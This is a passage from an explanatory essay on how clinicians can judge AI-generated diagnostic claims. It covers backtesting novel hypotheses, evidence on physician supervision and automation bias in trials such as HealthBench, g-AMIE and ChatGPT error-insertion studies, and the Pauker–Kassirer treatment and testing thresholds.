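The idea has a precedent in the work of the information scientist Don Swanson. In 1986 he noticed that some papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, and that others described how fish oil has the opposite effects. Hardly anyone had connected the two. A small trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped some of these patients. Developers have since tested automated systems by checking whether they make the same connection from papers published before 1986. Checking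 for one famous success is a poor test, though, because a system could find it and also produce thousands of bad ideas. Step 3 keeps all the unsupported claims for this reason.

Most of the claims will remain unresolved. If later papers support 40 of 1,000 claims, refute 20 and never address the rest, the success rate is 4% of all claims or 67% of those with an answer. The second figure is probably too high for the whole set, because researchers prefer to study promising ideas and publish positive results. The comparison with the simple program in step 6 is more informative. If later papers support only 10 of that program's 1,000 claims, the model did four times as well, though this could be partly because it produced more claims about fashionable subjects, which researchers were likely to study.

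Leakage is a more serious threat. Telling a model that has read about VEXAS to answer as if it were 2018 doesn't remove what it learned. The safest remedy is to use a model whose training data end before the chosen date, but that model will be older and usually weaker than the one doctors want to use. Answers can also leak through web pages and database entries that were changed after their original date, and a model with live search can look up the result. The rediscoveries in the June 2026 study may have a similar problem, because a laboratory that had diagnosed one of the children could have added the variant to a public database.

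The choice of questions can leak answers too. Somebody who combines inflamed cartilage, macrocytic anaemia and vacuoles in one question is using knowledge that came from the discovery of VEXAS. To prevent this, researchers could take every unexplained case from a hospital's files for a given year, including those that are still unsolved.

The cleanest test over time is to store and date a current model's unsupported claims now, then score them in five years. The model can't have seen papers that don't exist yet, but it will be obsolete by the time the results arrive.

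### Trusting a track record

If tests show that a model is usually right, doctors might reasonably rely on it without following every argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for decades without knowing how they worked, and plausible theories about disease have often led to treatments that failed. He argues that doctors should demand proof of accuracy rather than an explanation, and should use a system only for tasks it has been tested on.

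Durán and Jongsma (2021) develop a similar position, computational reliabilism, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* On this view, people can be justified in believing a system's output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow that process. The signs of reliability they list are technical validation, robustness when conditions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that a justified belief does not by itself justify a physician in acting on it.

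The arrhythmia trial supports London's view, since doctors had an explanation and it misled them. For routine tasks, the necessary record of correct answers is also easy to calculate. If a system has made no errors in *n* independent cases, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300 correct answers would put it below 1%.

This argument applies less well to novel claims. Aspirin has a track record because people took the same drug many times. A model that proposes a new disease is more like a company with a new drug, which no regulator would approve just because the company's earlier drugs had worked. Nobody has tested the new claim, and if it is also a new kind of claim, similar claims have no track record either.

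A defender could answer that every claim belongs to some class, but claim 6 belongs to at least two, and their success rates could be very different. It was a particular model's explanation of joint and blood disease, and it also proposed an undescribed disease. Suppose the model had been right about 80% of 500 patients with joint disease, but right about only one of the 20 undescribed diseases it had proposed. The record on undescribed diseases seems more relevant to claim 6, but with so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. The 80% figure is more precise, but it may not apply to claim 6.

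Backtesting can make the relevant class larger by grouping claims that went beyond the literature of their time and measuring how often they were right. A doctor might reasonably order sequencing based on that rate. But the rate would be an average over many claims of very uneven quality. In 2019, the copper diagnosis and the VEXAS diagnosis would have been in the same class and been assigned the same rate.

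## What the clinician can judge, and when to act on an unchecked claim

A model's success rate on similar claims is an average, but a doctor has to decide what to do for one patient. Plans for medical AI usually rely on her to catch the model's mistakes. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cautions that people don't always review AI output effectively and consistently. Her review is even less reliable if the model reasons better than she does, as the two *Science* papers suggest it now can on some written cases.

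### Editing an answer that is already better

OpenAI tested whether physicians could improve a model's answers as part of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations built with 262 doctors. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against detailed medical criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians who edited answers from September 2024 models improved them, while physicians who wrote answers without help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored those from physicians.

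In 2026, OpenAI published a harder version, HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on it in OpenAI's software for clinicians and 48.1 without that software. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. Both comparisons used answers that physicians wrote themselves, so neither shows whether a physician could still improve the model's answers.

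OpenAI built these evaluations and ran its own models on them, and doctors don't normally write chat replies. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that rubrics of this kind penalise omissions more heavily than unnecessary medical tests, so the scoring may also favour long answers.

Still, there is a general reason to expect editing to stop helping. If a doctor overrules the model every time they disagree, the result is as accurate as she is alone. She improves on the model only if she can tell when she is likely to be right. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that a second opinion adds safety only if the clinician and the model don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

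Most experiments suggest that people find this difficult. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. A 2024 trial with 50 physicians, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, fits this pattern. Physicians with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

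### Physicians supervising g-AMIE

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) studied how physicians supervise g-AMIE, a Google system that questions patients by text but leaves all medical advice to a physician. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. After each conversation, g-AMIE wrote a note containing a differential diagnosis and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. Supervising physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, read the note alongside the full conversation, edited the note, and decided whether to send the message.

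Two groups of clinicians also took histories in the same scenarios, and the supervisors didn't know who had written each note. Independent physicians then judged whether the edits had improved the diagnoses. The last column is calculated from the published share of scenarios in which the edits had not improved the diagnoses.

| Author of the note | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Edits improved the diagnosis |
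|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 16.7% |

Supervisors helped least with the best notes. They made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7% of scenarios, about three times as often as they improved them.

They were much better at correcting facts. All three groups sometimes recorded things the patient hadn't said or left out things he had, and Vedadi and colleagues found that the supervisors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had fabricated. In one note, g-AMIE omitted a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A supervisor could find that mistake by reading the conversation, without judging the diagnostic reasoning.

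The poor result for editing is partly due to the study's design. Many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, sometimes by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. The supervisors and the raters may also have had different readers in mind, and supervisors wanted more ways to contact the patient than the software gave them. Because the scenarios had known answers, the study didn't test whether a physician can recognise a sound new diagnosis.

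### Following wrong advice

A supervisor who can't improve good answers would still be valuable if she stopped bad ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether physicians do this. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary references, or both. Half of the physicians saw the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

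| Outcome | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model. The scores are averages over all six cases, so if the whole loss in reasoning came from the three cases with errors, the loss averaged about 28 points on those cases. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

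Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

Deferring to a model is often the right choice. In *Scalable Evaluation*, physicians who reviewed AI recommendations on specialist cases doubled their adherence to published guidance, from 30.2% to 60.4%. They left their first plan unchanged in only 7.5% of these cases, compared with 22.1% of familiar clinic cases. But guidance existed for the specialist cases, so someone could have checked the advice against it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when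 an output is harder to corroborate. If so, doctors will tend to defer most on novel claims, which are the hardest for them to check.

Asking the model for an explanation may not help. A review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

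A warning from other models did help in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a coloured light for each case, based on the average rating from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the three models were not especially likely to share them. If the models had all learned the same mistake, the light could have been green, and it could have been red for a correct diagnosis that none of them recognised.

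### What a clinician can still judge

The supervising physicians did well when they could compare a statement with something in front of them. A doctor can check stated facts against the chart however well the model reasons, and she can examine the patient if she doubts the chart. Adam Rodman, who also worked on the Boston emergency study, told Narang (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026) that he hears hesitation in patients' voices and calls other people for information. He thinks models are not at all good at these parts of diagnosis.

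She can also find out what the patient wants, which the chart may not contain. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which patients at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE, a related Google system, before an urgent appointment. The study excluded visits about pregnancy or mental health, but in two conversations the patient turned out to want to discuss one of these, although the chart gave a different reason for the visit. A chatbot can evidently find this out too, but only from the patient.

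In the same study, physicians rated diagnoses and plans from AMIE and from the patients' own clinicians without knowing the source of each. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

Clinicians can usually judge whether a proposed test or treatment is safe from what is already known about the procedure, even if the diagnosis behind it is new. In one case in *Scalable Evaluation*, a physician rejected a model's advice to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before tests had confirmed the diagnosis. The physician could see that treatment should wait without knowing whether the diagnosis was right.

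Finally, a doctor can see whether a prediction came true, provided it names something somebody will measure. Eight weeks after the Boston appointments, three physicians decided on final diagnoses from the patients' records. AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases. But in 52 of the 98, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may only have agreed with a clinician's best guess.

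A doctor has nothing comparable to look at when an inferential step is new. She may notice that the step has no reason behind it, as in the VEXAS answer, but that doesn't make the conclusion false. If the step does come with a reason that she can't fault, it may be a discovery or a mistake she doesn't know enough to catch. Specialists might do better, but none of these studies tested them on a step that was both new and true.

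### The treatment threshold

A doctor doesn't have to settle whether a diagnosis is true before she acts on it. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be to justify treatment. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't, measured on the same scale. Treatment does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

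*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

With *B* = 8 and *H* = 2, the threshold is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. A more dangerous treatment with the same benefit but *H* = 32 has a threshold of 32 ÷ 40, or 0.8. A claim with a probability of 0.5 would justify the first treatment but not the second.

*H* and *B* depend on the patient's wishes. If a side effect would end a violinist's career, *H* might be 8 for her instead of 2, which would raise the threshold to 0.5.

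Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). This gives two thresholds. Suppose a test detects a share *s* of people with the disease, wrongly flags a share *f* of those without it, and itself does harm *T*. Testing, and treating only if the result is positive, is better than doing nothing when *p* is above

(*fH* + *T*) ÷ (*fH* + *sB*)

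and better than treating immediately when *p* is below

[(1 − *f*)*H* − *T*] ÷ [(1 − *f*)*H* + (1 − *s*)*B*]

For the dangerous treatment and a safe, accurate blood test (*s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.01, *T* = 0.1), the thresholds are about 0.06 and 0.97. If an unchecked diagnosis has a 10% chance of being right, treating at once does 28 units of harm on average, whereas testing first gains about 0.3 units. A positive result raises the probability to 91%, which is enough to justify the treatment.

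The test has to be safe as well as informative. If it were a risky biopsy with *T* = 1, the lower threshold would rise to 0.18, and the same claim would no longer justify testing. *T* also includes any harm from waiting for the result. When a patient may die before the result arrives, the doctor has to use the simpler formula to decide between treating now and not treating.

### When the probability comes from the model

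All these calculations need a value for *p*. If the doctor takes it from the model that proposed the diagnosis, she is using one unchecked claim to justify acting on another. Suppose the model gives its diagnosis a probability of 90%, but only 30% of such diagnoses are right. The table shows the average result of treating.

| Treatment | If the 90% is correct | If the true figure is 30% |
|---|---|---|
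| Safer (*H* = 2) | +7 | +1 |
| Dangerous (*H* = 32) | +4 | −20 |

The safer treatment is worth giving even if the model is overconfident, but the dangerous one would then do serious harm. The formula works correctly in both cases and doesn't show whether *p* is wrong.

Testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, a positive blood test raised the probability from 10% to 91%. If the true starting probability was 1%, the same result raises it only to 48%, well below the threshold for the dangerous treatment. A doctor who trusted the model's 10% would give the treatment anyway. With a more specific test (*f* = 0.001), a positive result raises even a starting probability of 1% to 90%.

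She should therefore take *p* from another source, such as a record of how often similar claims proved right, and check whether her decision stays the same across the plausible range. For the imagined model that was right about one of 20 undescribed diseases, that range was almost zero to 25%. No probability in that range justifies the dangerous treatment. The safer one is justified at only some of those probabilities, so she has no firm basis for giving it either. A test that is very specific and nearly harmless (*f* = 0.001 and *T* = 0.01) is worth ordering at any probability above about 0.6%, which covers most of the range.

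*H* and *B* shouldn't come only from the model either. The harms of an existing drug are often published even if the diagnosis isn't, so the doctor can look them up. The benefit is harder to estimate for a disease that nobody has treated before.

### Sorting the claims in an answer

The following procedure combines the evidence on checkers, tests and supervision. It is not an established standard, and it would need its own trial before any hospital relied on it.

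1. Split the answer into atomic claims, and write each inferential step as a separate claim.
2. Sort the claims into the four groups in the table.
3. Mark the claims that the proposed test or treatment depends on.
4. Base the decision on the least certain of these, however many of the others have good sources.

| Kind of claim | What the doctor does | What she tells the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced | Reads the source and checks that it supports the claim and covers patients like this one | What research has found, and how strong the evidence is |
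| Checkable in the chart | Compares it with the original notes and results, and asks or examines the patient if they may be wrong | What the record contains, so that he can correct it |
| Testable | Writes down the predicted result, then orders the test if it is safe and could change his care | That this is one possibility, and what each result would mean |
| None of these | Looks for a prediction she could test, asks a specialist, and does not base a dangerous treatment on it | That an AI system suggested it, and that nobody yet knows whether it is right |

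The fourth step is meant to prevent the misplaced confidence that Recchia and colleagues saw in people who had researched an answer. The wording for testable claims resembles the list of possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, that AMIE gave the Boston patients to discuss with their clinician.

When a claim falls in the last group, the doctor can still offer a treatment as a monitored trial if it is safe enough that even a low, independent estimate of *p* exceeds the threshold. She can also recheck the claim later, because new research may move it into another group.

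In the imagined answer from 2019, the doctor could check claim 1 in the man's chart, and claims 2 to 5 had sources. Claim 7, that sequencing would show a mutation, was testable. The step from these facts to a single mutation that explained everything belonged to the last group. The doctor could have ordered sequencing and a copper test, and told the man that he might have either of two conditions, one of which no doctor had described.

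If his copper was low, she could have treated him with supplements. If sequencing had found an acquired X-linked mutation, claim 7 would have been right. But on the earlier figures, claim 6 would still have had only about an 8% chance of being true, which is below even the 0.2 threshold for the safer treatment. She would have had good reason to send his samples to a research laboratory, but not to treat him for the new disease.
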